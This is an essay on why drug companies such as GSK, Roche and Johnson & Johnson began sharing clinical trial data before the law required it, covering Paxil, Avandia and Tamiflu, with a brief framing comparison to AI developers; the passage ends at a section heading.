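# Why drug companies shared clinical trial data before regulators required it, and whether AI developers face the same pressures

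## What could outsiders see of a drug trial before 2012?

A clinical trial tests a medicine on volunteers. The company that hopes to sell the medicine usually pays for the trial and keeps the records. For decades, drug companies and the government agencies that licensed their products treated those records as confidential. Then several of the largest companies began to offer them to outsiders. In October 2012 the British drug maker GSK pledged to let researchers apply for patient-level data, meaning each participant's records with identifying details removed. The American and European trade associations issued joint commitments on data sharing in July 2013, and in January 2014 Johnson & Johnson let a group at Yale University decide who could use its trial data. No law required any of this. Scandal, campaigning, the prospect of regulation, cost and personal conviction are all plausible explanations.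 The answer matters beyond medicine because the companies that train the most capable AI models also hold information that outsiders want, and they may feel some of these pressures and not others.

### One trial, from patient to journal

In *Benefits and harms in clinical trials of duloxetine*, Maund, Tendal and colleagues (2014) compared every kind of document they could get on nine trials of duloxetine, Eli Lilly's antidepressant, sold as Cymbalta. The largest, labelled trial 9, recruited 533 patients with depression. Everyone took duloxetine for 12 weeks, followed by a 26-week randomised comparison with placebo.

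Doctors in a trial first record each patient's depression scores, side effects and reasons for dropping out, and the company gathers these patient-level data into a database. In 2011 only the company and, in some cases, a regulator could analyse that database.

The company uses the trial data to write a clinical study report (CSR) for regulators, a long account of one trial's design, methods and results. CSRs have followed a common international format since 1995. They contain the trial's protocol, tables of benefits and harms, a short narrative on each death or other serious event and, in appendices, listings of patient-level data. But *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues, 2012) points out that the format does not require those listings to be machine-readable, and hundreds of printed pages are very hard to reanalyse.

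The nine clinical study reports (CSRs) on duloxetine averaged 1,525 pages. Maund and colleagues got them from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union. They came as 47 files, which the team had to run through character-recognition software to make searchable, and some appendices were missing. The team received the files in May 2011, a few months after the EMA began releasing such documents on request. Before then, almost nobody outside the company and the regulators read CSRs.

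The public sources gave much less detail. Only trial 9 appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials, which sometimes includes summary results. Its entry contained no results. Lilly's own online register had a report on every trial, averaging 33 pages. In principle anyone could read these reports, but the links did not open for Maund and colleagues, who had to ask Lilly for the file. Journal articles averaged ten pages, and trial 9 had three of them, on different phases.

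Journal articles and register reports left out serious information that was in the CSRs. The CSR for trial 9 listed four suicide attempts in the first 12 weeks, three of them definite and one "possible". Two of the three journal articles included the definite ones. Lilly's register report included none, because the company's register reports covered only adverse events with a total incidence of at least 2%. Although that cut-off is a reasonable way to shorten a table, it should not have been applied to suicide attempts.

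Across the trials, journal articles omitted a median of 406 adverse events that had emerged or worsened during treatment, and register reports omitted a median of 166. Two trials were never published in a journal, and neither had shown a significant benefit. A third trial's main result was not significant in its CSR but was significant in the journal article, which analysed a different set of patients. The CSRs also had faults, including contradictory entries on seven serious adverse events, but Maund and colleagues saw no bias in these faults.

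### What the law required

The United States had made registration compulsory in 1997 for trials that tested whether drugs worked against serious or life-threatening diseases, but companies complied inconsistently. *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication* (Williams, 2007), a briefing for Congress, cites an analysis by the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found only 48% of cancer drug trials on the register in 2002. The share was below 10% for some other serious diseases. A 2005 survey put compliance at 67% of companies, but it used a different method, so the two figures do not show whether compliance changed.

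Congress went further in 2007. The new statute required sponsors to register nearly every controlled drug trial with an American connection within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, according to ClinicalTrials.gov's guide *FDAAA 801 Requirements*. Phase 1 trials, the small early studies of safety and dose, were exempt. Summary results were due within 12 months of the trial's completion, but only if the FDA had approved the drug. A company whose trial finished before approval could wait until 30 days after approval, and a company that abandoned a drug did not have to post any results. The statute also excluded trials that had finished before late December 2007, and with them most of the evidence behind the medicines that doctors were then prescribing.

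The duty was narrow, and the results it required were only totals and averages. The statute's text, which the register reprinted as *FDA Amendments Act (FDAAA), Section 801* (2008), defines "basic results" as a table describing the patients in each arm of the trial, a table of values for each outcome with suitable statistical tests, a contact person, and a note of any agreement restricting what the investigators could publish or discuss. Adverse event reporting was to follow 18 to 24 months after enactment (National Library of Medicine, 2008). The government did not enforce the rule vigorously. Years later, *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, a comparison of trial documents, cited a tracking website on which 32% of studies had no posted results and no fines had been recorded.

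Regulators saw far more but kept most of it confidential. A company's application to the FDA includes raw data, which the agency's statisticians use to check the company's analyses. But even after the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, the FDA maintained that the law did not cover test data on safety and effectiveness, according to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012). The FDA did publish its own reviews of approved drugs. In Europe, Wieseler and her co-authors, who work for the institute that assesses treatments for Germany's public health insurers, asked the EMA in March 2007 for the CSRs on an inhaled insulin whose manufacturer had refused to supply them. The agency answered that it needed the manufacturer's consent. Two researchers in Copenhagen asked the agency that year for reports on two anti-obesity drugs, and received them only in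 February 2011, after complaining to the European Ombudsman.

One reasonable argument for secrecy was that a rival could use the data from one country to win approval for a competing product in another without paying for any trials. American courts had accepted this as a reason for the FDA to refuse disclosure. The worry had some basis, since Mello, Francer and colleagues note in *Preparing for Responsible Sharing of Clinical Trial Data* that competitors filed most of the requests when the EMA began releasing CSRs.

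So nothing required companies to make patient-level data public. The US statute required only summary tables, regulators treated any more detailed data they held as the company's property, and the leading medical journals asked only that a trial be registered. A researcher who wanted the records had to ask the company, which could refuse. Even the German institute, an official body, obtained full CSRs for fewer than 40% of the studies it assessed, and CSRs are easier to request than patient-level data.

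### Results that went missing

The clearest evidence of how much outsiders missed comes from antidepressants, because the FDA's reviews let researchers compare all the trials a company had filed with the ones doctors could read about. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, including duloxetine. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers then searched for a journal article on each trial, and when they found none, they sent the manufacturer a certified letter asking whether one existed.

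| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 94% of the trials positive. The FDA's figure was 51%.

Turner and colleagues also measured how far this inflated the drugs' apparent benefit, using a standard effect size: the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the pooled standard deviation. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full set of FDA reviews, an increase of 32%. The omission of unpublished trials accounts for a bit more than half of that gap. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 in the FDA's analysis, so the rest of the gap, from 0.37 to 0.41, must come from how the articles presented those trials.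 In the full set of FDA reviews, the drugs as a group still beat placebo, but by less than the journals suggested.

The study could not determine whether journals had rejected the negative papers or never received them. Other evidence mostly suggests that journals were not to blame. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) cites a follow-up of research projects at American institutions, in which journals had rejected only 6 of 124 unpublished studies and most had never been submitted. The review also found selective reporting in 40 conditions, so the problem was not limited to antidepressants. It cites an analysis of 90 newly approved drugs, in which 43% of the more than 900 trials behind them had been published.

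Even published trials left out a lot of information. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) examined 101 trials for which manufacturers had provided the full clinical study report (CSR), covering 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects. The CSRs gave complete information on 86% of these outcomes, compared with 39% for journal articles and register reports combined. For 15 of the trials, the CSR was the only source. The manufacturers had chosen to cooperate, so the gap could well be wider for other trials.

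Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial testing whether it protected against colon polyps established that it raised the risk of heart disease. Thousands of lawsuits followed and made internal documents public. McGauran and colleagues describe some that concerned two trials in Alzheimer's disease. In April 2001, Merck's own pooled analysis of the two trials had shown a significant increase in deaths among patients on the drug, but the company did not disclose this to the FDA or publish it promptly. Both trials did appear in journals, in articles that reported the deaths without a statistical test and concluded that the drug was "well tolerated". A register would not have helped much here, because both trials had been published. An outsider would have needed the patient-level data to run the analysis that Merck ran.

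### The industry's own registers

Drug companies had been promising openness for ten years before GSK's pledge. Their American trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), adopted principles on communicating trial results in 2002. In October 2004, while Congress was scrutinizing Vioxx and antidepressants, PhRMA opened a voluntary online register for the results of recent controlled trials. GSK set up its own register that year to settle a lawsuit over its antidepressant Paxil. PhRMA meanwhile opposed publishing details of trials at an early stage, arguing, as Williams reports, that early data did little for doctors and patients and could alert competitors.

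Critics objected that if a company posts results only when it chooses to, outsiders can't tell which trials are missing. They wanted compulsory registration at the start of a trial, before anyone knows how it will turn out. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) traces the call for an international register to a 1986 paper by John Simes, who had pooled trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer from the published literature and, separately, from registers, and got different answers. The editors of the leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, refusing trials that had not been on a public register before the first patient enrolled. This gave companies a stronger incentive than anything PhRMA had offered, because they need journal articles to promote their drugs.

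The voluntary registers did give outsiders some information. Half of the 101 trials that Wieseler and Wolfram's team examined had a register report, mostly on companies' own websites, and 17 had one on the shared site clinicalstudyresults.org, which had closed by the time the team published. Many of those trials were older than the registers, so this is a harsh test of them. Still, all the promises of these years covered only the existence of trials and their summary results, not patient-level data.

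### Who decides on a request

When companies started to offer such data, they used controlled access, in which a researcher applies, states a purpose and signs a contract. The programmes of 2013 and 2014 differed most in who decided whether to approve an application.

A company can appoint a panel of outside experts to judge requests for data from its own trials, as GSK did in 2013. The company chooses the panel's members and writes its terms, even if the panel then judges requests independently.

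Several companies can also share a portal, with one list of trials and one application form, which makes it easier to combine trials of rival drugs. *ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com* is the main example, and researchers eventually got the duloxetine records through it. *Do side effects of antidepressants impact efficacy estimates*, a later reanalysis, used data from fifteen of Lilly's trials, though the records of one trial in the FDA's approval file were unavailable. Each company on a shared portal can still keep a veto over requests for its data.

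A company can also let an outside body make the final decision, as Johnson & Johnson did with Yale's YODA Project. Mello and colleagues leaned towards this model in October 2013. They proposed an independent board that weighs the scientific merit of a request, the applicants' expertise and the likely benefit to public health against possible harm to patients and to the company. The company can put its case to the board but cannot block release. The group doubted that the public would trust a system in which companies controlled every decision. The group also had ties to the industry, since one author worked for PhRMA and the Harvard centre that convened them took money from drug companies.

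### Timeline, 2004 to 2014

By late 2012 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was also pushing for disclosure. *Getting More Generous with the Truth* (*PLOS Medicine* editors, 2013) quotes its director telling a workshop that November that the agency had decided to publish trial data and was now deciding how.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | New York's attorney general sues GSK over Paxil |
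| 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx |
| October 2004 | PhRMA opens its voluntary results register |
| 2005 | Leading medical journals make prior registration a condition of publication |
| September 2007 | The US statute on registration and summary results becomes law |
| January 2008 | Turner and colleagues publish their antidepressant study |
| November 2010 | The EMA announces that it will release CSRs on request |
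| 2011 | Medtronic, a device maker, agrees to share data on a bone-growth product through Yale |
| October 2012 | GSK pledges access to patient-level data |
| November 2012 | The EMA commits itself to publishing trial data |
| February 2013 | Roche, the maker of Tamiflu, promises wider access to its data |
| June 2013 | The EMA issues a draft policy that includes patient-level data |
| July 2013 | PhRMA and its European counterpart, EFPIA, issue their joint principles |
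| January 2014 | Johnson & Johnson gives Yale the final say over requests |
| October 2014 | The EMA adopts Policy 0070, on publishing the clinical data that companies submit |

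## Why did GSK move first?

By the time GSK offered its patient-level data to outsiders, it had spent eight years in legal trouble over trial results that doctors had not seen. In 2004 it settled a lawsuit about one drug with a binding promise to publish summary results for all its drugs. In 2007 two researchers used those summaries to argue that a second GSK drug raised the risk of heart attacks. In July 2012 the company pleaded guilty to federal charges involving both drugs, and three months later it pledged to share the patient-level data.

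GSK probably made its pledge partly to repair its reputation. Three other circumstances could also have contributed. A settlement had already forced the company to disclose more than most of its rivals, its chief executive was giving away other kinds of research, and the European regulator had begun to release documents that companies considered their own.

### Paxil and the leaked memo

The first drug was paroxetine, an antidepressant that GSK sold in the United States as Paxil. The FDA had never approved it for patients under 18, but doctors could still prescribe it to them. SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GSK in December 2000, tested it on depressed adolescents between 1994 and 1998 in a trial known as Study 329. The US government later alleged that paroxetine failed to show a benefit on either of the two primary measures, or on the five secondary measures that the researchers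 had defined in advance (Babcock and Rains, 2013, *Corporate Integrity Agreements 2012*). It also alleged that the researchers then added several more measures, and that the drug beat placebo on some of those.

A 1998 internal memo advised the company to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit the commercial damage. Another passage, quoted by Fernández-González, called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had not demonstrated efficacy. The company's manuscript, submitted to the medical journal *JAMA* in 1999, described paroxetine as safe and effective. *JAMA*'s reviewers objected that the effect differed little from placebo. Reviewers at a psychiatric journal were also critical, but that journal published the article in 2001.

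The article did not report that the drug had failed on its primary measures. It described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and attributed only one of 11 serious adverse events, a headache, to the drug. Five of the events, which the company had labelled "emotional lability", were in fact suicidal thoughts, suicidal gestures or overdoses. Two other trials in young people, Studies 377 and 701, also failed to show that the drug worked, and the company published neither.

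The memo leaked, and the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* wrote about it early in 2004. On 2 June, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud. No American law then required companies to publish their trial results, so Spitzer's case was about deception. According to CNN/Money's *Spitzer sues Glaxo over Paxil* (2004), he accused the company of withholding negative findings since 1998 and misrepresenting the drug's safety and effectiveness in young people.

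The two sides settled on 26 August. GSK paid $2.5 million, which the Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results By 2006* called "relatively modest". Spitzer had wanted an amount based on the profits from Paxil prescriptions for children and adolescents with mood disorders, which had brought in $55 million in 2002. The larger burden was a compulsory online register. By the end of 2005, GSK had to post a summary of every study completed since its formation in December 2000, plus any older study likely to matter to a doctor's judgment. For drugs already on sale, new results were due within ten months of a trial's end. GSK also had to buy half-page advertisements for the register in seven medical journals. *New standard of disclosure set* (Kondro, 2004) reported that the duty would last ten years.

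The lawsuit may not have prompted GSK to create the register. GSK's spokeswoman said in CBS News' *Glaxo Settles Paxil Lawsuit* that the company had been working on these disclosure policies for months before Spitzer sued. But GSK took public steps only after the suit, posting its Paxil results eight days later, on 10 June, and announcing the register on 18 June. The settlement then required the register and set deadlines for it.

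GSK also gave two different reasons for settling. In its official statement, quoted in American Medical News' *Drug firm settles New York lawsuit over Paxil data* (2004), the company called the accusations "unfounded" and cited the cost and time of a defence. Another spokeswoman told Kondro that the company had acted out of a sense of civic responsibility. GSK's later statements about why it shared patient-level data therefore deserve some caution.

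### What the register revealed about Avandia

GSK began with its diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia. On 1 September 2004, less than a week after the settlement, GSK was due to post the results of 65 Avandia trials. KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today* reports that 30 employees had spent a month assembling them.

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleague Kathy Wolski then used the register to study whether Avandia raised the risk of heart attack and cardiovascular death, which most of the trials had not been designed to test. Regulators had approved the drug because it lowered blood sugar. Cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with type 2 diabetes, so a drug that lowered blood sugar but damaged the heart could do more harm than good. For *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk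 of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) screened 116 trials and pooled the 42 that had lasted more than 24 weeks, had a randomised comparison group and had recorded at least one heart attack or cardiovascular death. They found 35 of the 42 through GSK's register, including 26 that had never appeared in a journal. Without unpublished trials, they would have had only 15 to pool.

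The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone than in the comparison groups (an odds ratio of 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98). For cardiovascular death the odds ratio was 1.64, but the interval ran from 0.98 to 2.74, which just includes 1 (no effect). In the raw totals, heart attacks were slightly less common on the drug, with 86 among 15,560 patients (about 0.55%) compared with 72 among 12,283 others (about 0.59%). These totals are misleading because the trials differed in length and in how they divided patients between the groups. Nissen and Wolski therefore compared the groups within each trial and then combined the comparisons.

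GSK's results were on a public website because the New York settlement over Paxil required it (Medical Xpress, 2010). A lawsuit about an antidepressant had therefore exposed a possible danger in a diabetes drug, which nobody involved in the suit seems to have anticipated.

The summaries still lacked the detail needed to settle the question. They did not record when each heart attack happened, so Nissen and Wolski could not use the more powerful methods that depend on timing. They also could not tell whether a patient who had a heart attack was the same patient who later died. There were so few events that reclassifying a handful could have changed the result. In 2007, five years before the pledge, Nissen and Wolski therefore called on GSK to give its source data to an outside academic centre for analysis. GSK later named a similar arrangement as its long-term aim.

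FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk, and Avandia (rosiglitazone) received a warning about heart damage that year, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of diabetes drugs. Later evidence from a trial called RECORD was less alarming. The trial followed 4,447 patients for an average of 5.5 years, and those on rosiglitazone had no more cardiovascular hospitalisations and deaths overall than those on older drugs, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. RECORD was inconclusive on heart attacks alone because too few occurred.

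GSK could have drawn either of two lessons from this. One was that disclosure is dangerous, since a critic had used the results GSK posted to damage one of its drugs. The other was that the danger lies in disclosing only part of the data, because that gives outsiders enough to raise an alarm but too little to test it properly. GSK could not easily have acted on the first lesson, since the settlement obliged it to keep the register open until 2014.

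### What the guilty plea required

Federal investigators had been looking into GSK's marketing since 2004, and a separate investigation covered Avandia. The 2007 analysis may have encouraged the Avandia investigation, but the register is much more closely connected to the analysis than to the criminal case. On 5 July 2012 the company pleaded guilty in a Boston court to three misdemeanours. Two were for misbranding the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin, which GSK had promoted for uses the FDA had not approved. The third was for omitting certain Avandia safety data from annual reports that the FDA required between 2001 and 2007. The Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012) adds that GSK had given the FDA the Avandia data in other forms.

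GSK paid $3 billion in all, including $1 billion in criminal penalties. It was the largest health care fraud settlement in American history. Only $243 million of it was for failing to report data on Avandia. Another $657 million settled civil claims that GSK had misled doctors about the drug's safety. The Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* shows that most of the rest concerned promotion for unapproved uses, kickbacks to doctors and false price reports.

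GSK also signed a five-year agreement with the inspector general of the US health department. Companies accept such agreements so that federal health programmes will keep paying for their products. If this one had required GSK to share patient-level data, GSK would have been presenting an obligation as generosity when it made the October pledge.

The terms on research come close to that in some respects. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* records that GSK already posted summary results and protocol summaries on its register, including results from trials it had stopped early. It requires the company to continue, and to give 30 days' notice before materially changing these practices. The agreement ran to the end of 2017, three years beyond the New York settlement, but these clauses covered only studies of products already on the market and paid for by federal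 programmes. The Department of Justice's list of measures goes further, and includes publishing all of GSK's studies in humans, whatever their outcome, and publishing final trial protocols so that outsiders could analyse the results properly.

GSK seems to have offered the patient-level data voluntarily. The agreement's clauses on research and the Department's list cover protocols, summaries and articles, but not patient-level data. However, GSK also promised in October to seek journal publication for every trial, whether the results were good or bad, and the government had already secured that commitment in July. News reports gave the two promises equal prominence.

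### The pledge and the portal

Andrew Witty, GSK's chief executive, presented the pledge on 11 October 2012 at the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity in London. GSK also said it would let researchers use about 200 compounds that had shown activity against tuberculosis, and would put another £5 million into a laboratory in Spain where outside scientists worked on diseases of poor countries. In its own announcement, GSK listed the tuberculosis compounds first and the trial data third.

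GSK would let researchers apply for anonymised patient-level data on medicines that regulators had approved or that the company had abandoned. BioCentury's *GSK pledges to release detailed data to researchers* (2012) reported that the offer covered "globally conducted" trials since 2007 and every trial that started after January 2013. GSK did not define "globally conducted". It would consider requests for older data case by case.

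The online portal opened in May 2013 with a wider scope:

| Trials | Access through the portal |
|---|---|
| Global trials since 2007 | Included at the launch |
| Global trials from December 2000 to 2006 | GSK to add them over the next two years |
| All trials starting in or after 2013, including local ones | Included |

GSK listed a trial only after the medicine had been approved or dropped and a journal had accepted the results, though it also promised to list trials that were never published. It left out medicines whose data it had no legal right to share, for example because it had licensed them to another company.

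The dates mattered because of the trials that had caused the trouble. Study 329 ended in 1998 and Study 377 in the same year, so both fell outside even the extended range. Many of the Avandia trials that Nissen and Wolski had pooled were too old for the original offer, which began in the year their analysis came out. A researcher who wanted to re-examine GSK's worst episodes would have depended on the company's discretion. (Outside researchers did publish a reanalysis of Study 329, in 2015.)

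Applicants had to submit a scientific protocol and promise to publish their findings. A panel of four judged the applications. Brian Strom, a professor of public health at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired it. The other members were Marc Buyse, a biostatistician at Hasselt University who had founded a drug development institute; Bartha Maria Knoppers, who held a chair in law and medicine at McGill University; and John Hughes, a patient and public representative on a British clinical research board. None of them worked for GSK, but GSK had appointed them all, originally to advise on the system's design. Successful applicants worked on the data inside a password-protected website, which protected patients' privacy and let GSK check that the data was used only for the approved purpose.

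GSK described this as a temporary arrangement. It wanted an independent third party to run a system holding trials from many organisations, and to appoint and oversee the reviewers. Patrick Vallance, who ran its drug research, said he hoped a public or charitable body would take this on "as soon as possible". Later in 2013 GSK moved its trials to a request system that several companies shared. It was still aiming for an independent body, although the panel had not yet refused anyone. Of the 16 requests GSK counted by the end of November, it had approved 12 and was processing four.

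### What the critics doubted

Fiona Godlee, the editor of the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*), congratulated GSK, called the move overdue in some ways, and said it put the company well ahead of its competitors. But she said in *Chemistry World* that much would depend on how the panel treated requests for older trials of controversial drugs, such as paroxetine and rosiglitazone. She was right to raise this, given the starting date GSK had set. Four months later, a *BMJ* news story, *GSK backs campaign for disclosure of trial data*, still noted that GSK had assembled the panel and that the panel might turn requests down.

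Nissen shared this worry. In RAPS's *In Shift, GSK to Publish Clinical Trials Data* (2012), he wondered whether someone who wanted to look critically at a drug still on the market would ever get access to the trial data. GSK replied that it would release data whatever the commercial consequences.

Ben Goldacre, a British doctor whose book *Bad Pharma* had just attacked the industry for withholding results, welcomed the initiative but said that "promises are not enough", because companies had broken them before. It would take the following decade to see whether GSK kept this one. He also pointed out that one company's pledge did nothing about results missing elsewhere in medicine, for which he blamed medical bodies, ethics committees and universities as well as companies. His objection is harder to answer than Godlee's, which GSK could meet with a fair panel, because he wanted to see years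 of consistent behaviour.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

The prospect of European regulation better explains why several companies moved in 2013 than why GSK moved before them, because a European rule would have applied to every company that sold medicines in Europe. GSK might well have expected some kind of rule. Reuters' story on the day of the pledge, which appears in CHEManager's *GlaxoSmithKline to Reveal More Drug Secrets* (2012), noted that the EMA had recently decided to open its stores of trial results to systematic scrutiny. The agency had also been releasing clinical study reports (CSRs) on request for almost two years. But GSK had no draft rule to respond to. Alzforum's *Opening the Doors to Clinical Trial Data* reports that the EMA started drafting its new policy with a workshop in November 2012, a month after Witty's speech.

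An explanation more specific to GSK is that it risked less embarrassment from releasing the records behind its trial results than a company whose failed trials were still unknown. Its register already held more than 2,000 records by 2006 and almost 5,000 result summaries by 2013, so anyone could see that an unfavourable trial existed and roughly how it had turned out. GSK might even have benefited, because if Avandia was safer than the 2007 analysis suggested, a better analysis of fuller data would have helped to show it, though this is speculation about what GSK was thinking.

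However, sharing patient-level data took a lot of work. Preparing the Avandia summaries in 2004 had taken 30 people a month, or about two weeks of one person's time per trial. Patient-level data also required anonymisation, a secure website and a panel. GSK had been running its register for eight years by the time of the pledge, which made it easier to go first but does not explain why it did so in October 2012.

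A company that goes first also gets to choose the design. GSK had some experience of this from negotiating with Spitzer over his fraud suit. The Pink Sheet observed in 2004 that the negotiations gave the company a chance to shape what might become the standard for the whole industry, and Eli Lilly soon announced a register similar to GSK's. In *Clinical Trials Registration*, Rockhold and Krall (2006), both GSK managers, presented the company's register as an industry first that others had followed.

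The portal's timing fits the same pattern. It opened a month before the EMA issued its draft policy and two months before the American and European trade associations published their principles, so a working system of controlled access existed when both documents came out. Vallance said openly that he wanted others to join, but a company that believed in its design would also have wanted that. GSK also said it wanted to hand over the job of appointing the panel, which is some evidence against the more cynical view that its aim was to keep control.

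Witty's wider programme is the part of GSK's move towards openness that most clearly predates its settlement with the government. GSK had released its leads for malaria drugs by 2010 and opened the Spanish laboratory that year. Company officials said these experiments had gone well and had led to the decision on trial data, The New York Times reported. Vallance argued that the more open the research, the more likely someone is to find a medicine. Witty told Chemistry World that the industry had wrongly feared that openness would "destroy the fundamental business model". When GSK signed up to the AllTrials campaign in February 2013, it pointed out that its pledge the previous October had already gone further than the campaigners asked.

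The weakness of this explanation is that malaria and tuberculosis drugs earn little money, so giving away early research on them costs a company little. Releasing trial records for a profitable medicine can reduce its sales, as had happened with Avandia. Few executives would take that risk just because sharing early research had gone well.

The remaining explanation is the guilty plea. Reporters immediately linked the pledge to it, and GSK came close to doing the same. RAPS quotes the company as saying "We've been caught by some things in the past". NextBillion's *GlaxoSmithKline opens door on data in bid to aid discovery of medicines* (2012), which reprints the *Guardian*'s report, described the pledge as partly an attempt to end suspicions that the company had secrets to hide. GSK clearly needed to address its reputation for concealment, and the pledge was aimed at that problem.

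Still, the three-month gap between plea and pledge is weaker evidence of a link than it looks. GSK and the government had reached an agreement in principle in November 2011, according to GSK's *GlaxoSmithKline concludes previously announced agreement in principle to resolve multiple investigations*, and GSK had already set aside the money. The plea in July 2012 was therefore not a surprise that required a quick response. GSK may sensibly have waited until the case closed before promising openness, but the gap is equally consistent with a plan that was already under way.

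Legal trouble doesn't usually lead to data sharing either. Babcock and Rains compared integrity agreements from 2007 to 2012 that contained terms on publications. The 14 drug companies with these agreements included Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Novartis and Merck. Abbott signed one in May 2012, after prosecutors had examined its misleading articles about the drug divalproex. GSK was the first major drug company to offer patient-level data, so none of these large rivals had responded to its own settlement that way. GSK's case was bigger than theirs, and GSK had been associated specifically with hidden results for eight years. That may be enough to explain why it moved first, but so may Witty's leadership.

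The dates fit both of these last two explanations, and the two may not have been clearly distinct inside GSK. When the company settled in July 2012, Witty expressed regret and said the offences came from "a different era for the company". He had run GSK since 2008, and he said acting openly was one of the priorities he had brought to the job. To make that believable, he needed to do something the old GSK would have refused to do, whether or not he would have done it anyway.

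## What did campaigners ask for, and what did companies give them?

In 2012, campaigners criticised Roche, the Swiss maker of the influenza drug Tamiflu, more than any other drug company. Roche had declined for three years to hand over the full reports of its trials. The dispute became part of a wider campaign called AllTrials, which began three months after GSK's pledge. Among other things, AllTrials wanted companies to publish their clinical study reports (CSRs). Most companies were more willing to let approved researchers apply for patient-level data, which AllTrials had not asked them to make public.

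### Roche and the Tamiflu reports

Governments bought large quantities of Tamiflu because they expected it to keep people out of hospital in a flu pandemic. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before the 2009 swine flu outbreak, according to Doshi and colleagues. Britain spent £424 million on almost 40 million units between 2006 and 2013. The National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013) reports that planners of the British purchase assumed antiviral drugs would cut both hospital admissions and deaths by 40 to 50%. In the paper that used this assumption, the government acknowledged that there was no published evidence of fewer deaths. The advisers who supplied the figure had relied partly on unpublished evidence.

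Most of the official claims about Tamiflu were based on one analysis from 2003, which pooled ten of Roche's trials and concluded that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions. Journals had published only two of the ten. The FDA knew of the same trials, decided they did not show that the drug reduced complications, and made Roche say so on the label.

In 2009 the British government commissioned a new review from the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network of researchers who assess medical evidence. The reviewers asked Roche for its data. Roche offered it under a confidentiality agreement that would have barred them from disclosing the data or the agreement's existence. The reviewers declined to sign. That December, after they set out their doubts in the *BMJ*, Roche publicly promised to provide "full study reports" on the ten trials within days.

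Roche then sent about 3,200 pages, which were only part of the reports. Over the next year and a half, it gave a series of reasons for sending no more. It said that the reviewers already had everything they needed, that some of them lacked independence, and that they had been copying journalists into the correspondence. The reviewers had done so, and they defended it. Roche also said that examining detailed data was the job of regulators. This argument was weak because Roche had not given the European Medicines Agency (EMA) full reports on at least 15 of the trials. The agency had apparently never asked for them.

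In October 2012 the *BMJ* published the reviewers' emails with Roche, along with Godlee's *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data* (2012), addressed to a British academic on Roche's board. She asked for the complete CSRs and for patient-level data in electronic form, which she said the reviewers would need for a proper analysis. By the reviewers' count, 60% of the patient data from Roche's large treatment trials had never been published. Roche said almost 80% of its Tamiflu data was published or otherwise available, as CIDRAP's *BMJ renews pressure on Roche to release all Tamiflu trial data* reports. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Roche included material it had put on the web.

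Roche gave way on 2 April 2013 and offered the reviewers clinical study reports (CSRs) on all 74 trials it had sponsored. *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials* (Cohen, 2013) reported that the company would first edit the reports to protect patients and "legitimate commercial interests".

The review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), came out a year later and drew on 107 CSRs on Tamiflu and Relenza, GSK's rival drug. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions (the estimated difference was 0.15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from -0.78 to 0.91). About one extra adult felt nauseous for every 28 treated, and one extra vomited for every 22. The drug appeared to reduce pneumonia when doctors reported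 it without confirming it, but not in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. The reviewers concluded that they could not tell from the trials whether Tamiflu prevents complications, because none of the trials had defined the complications properly.

The stockpiles may still have been worthwhile. The trials provided little evidence about severely ill patients, and *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* cites observational studies, which are less reliable than trials but consistently suggest that Tamiflu reduces deaths in that group. The National Audit Office thought a stockpile for at least a quarter of the population was probably justified even on cautious assumptions. But governments had bought their stockpiles before anyone outside Roche had seen all the evidence, and CSRs were enough to show how weak the evidence on complications was.

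### "Bad Pharma" and the *BMJ*'s new rule

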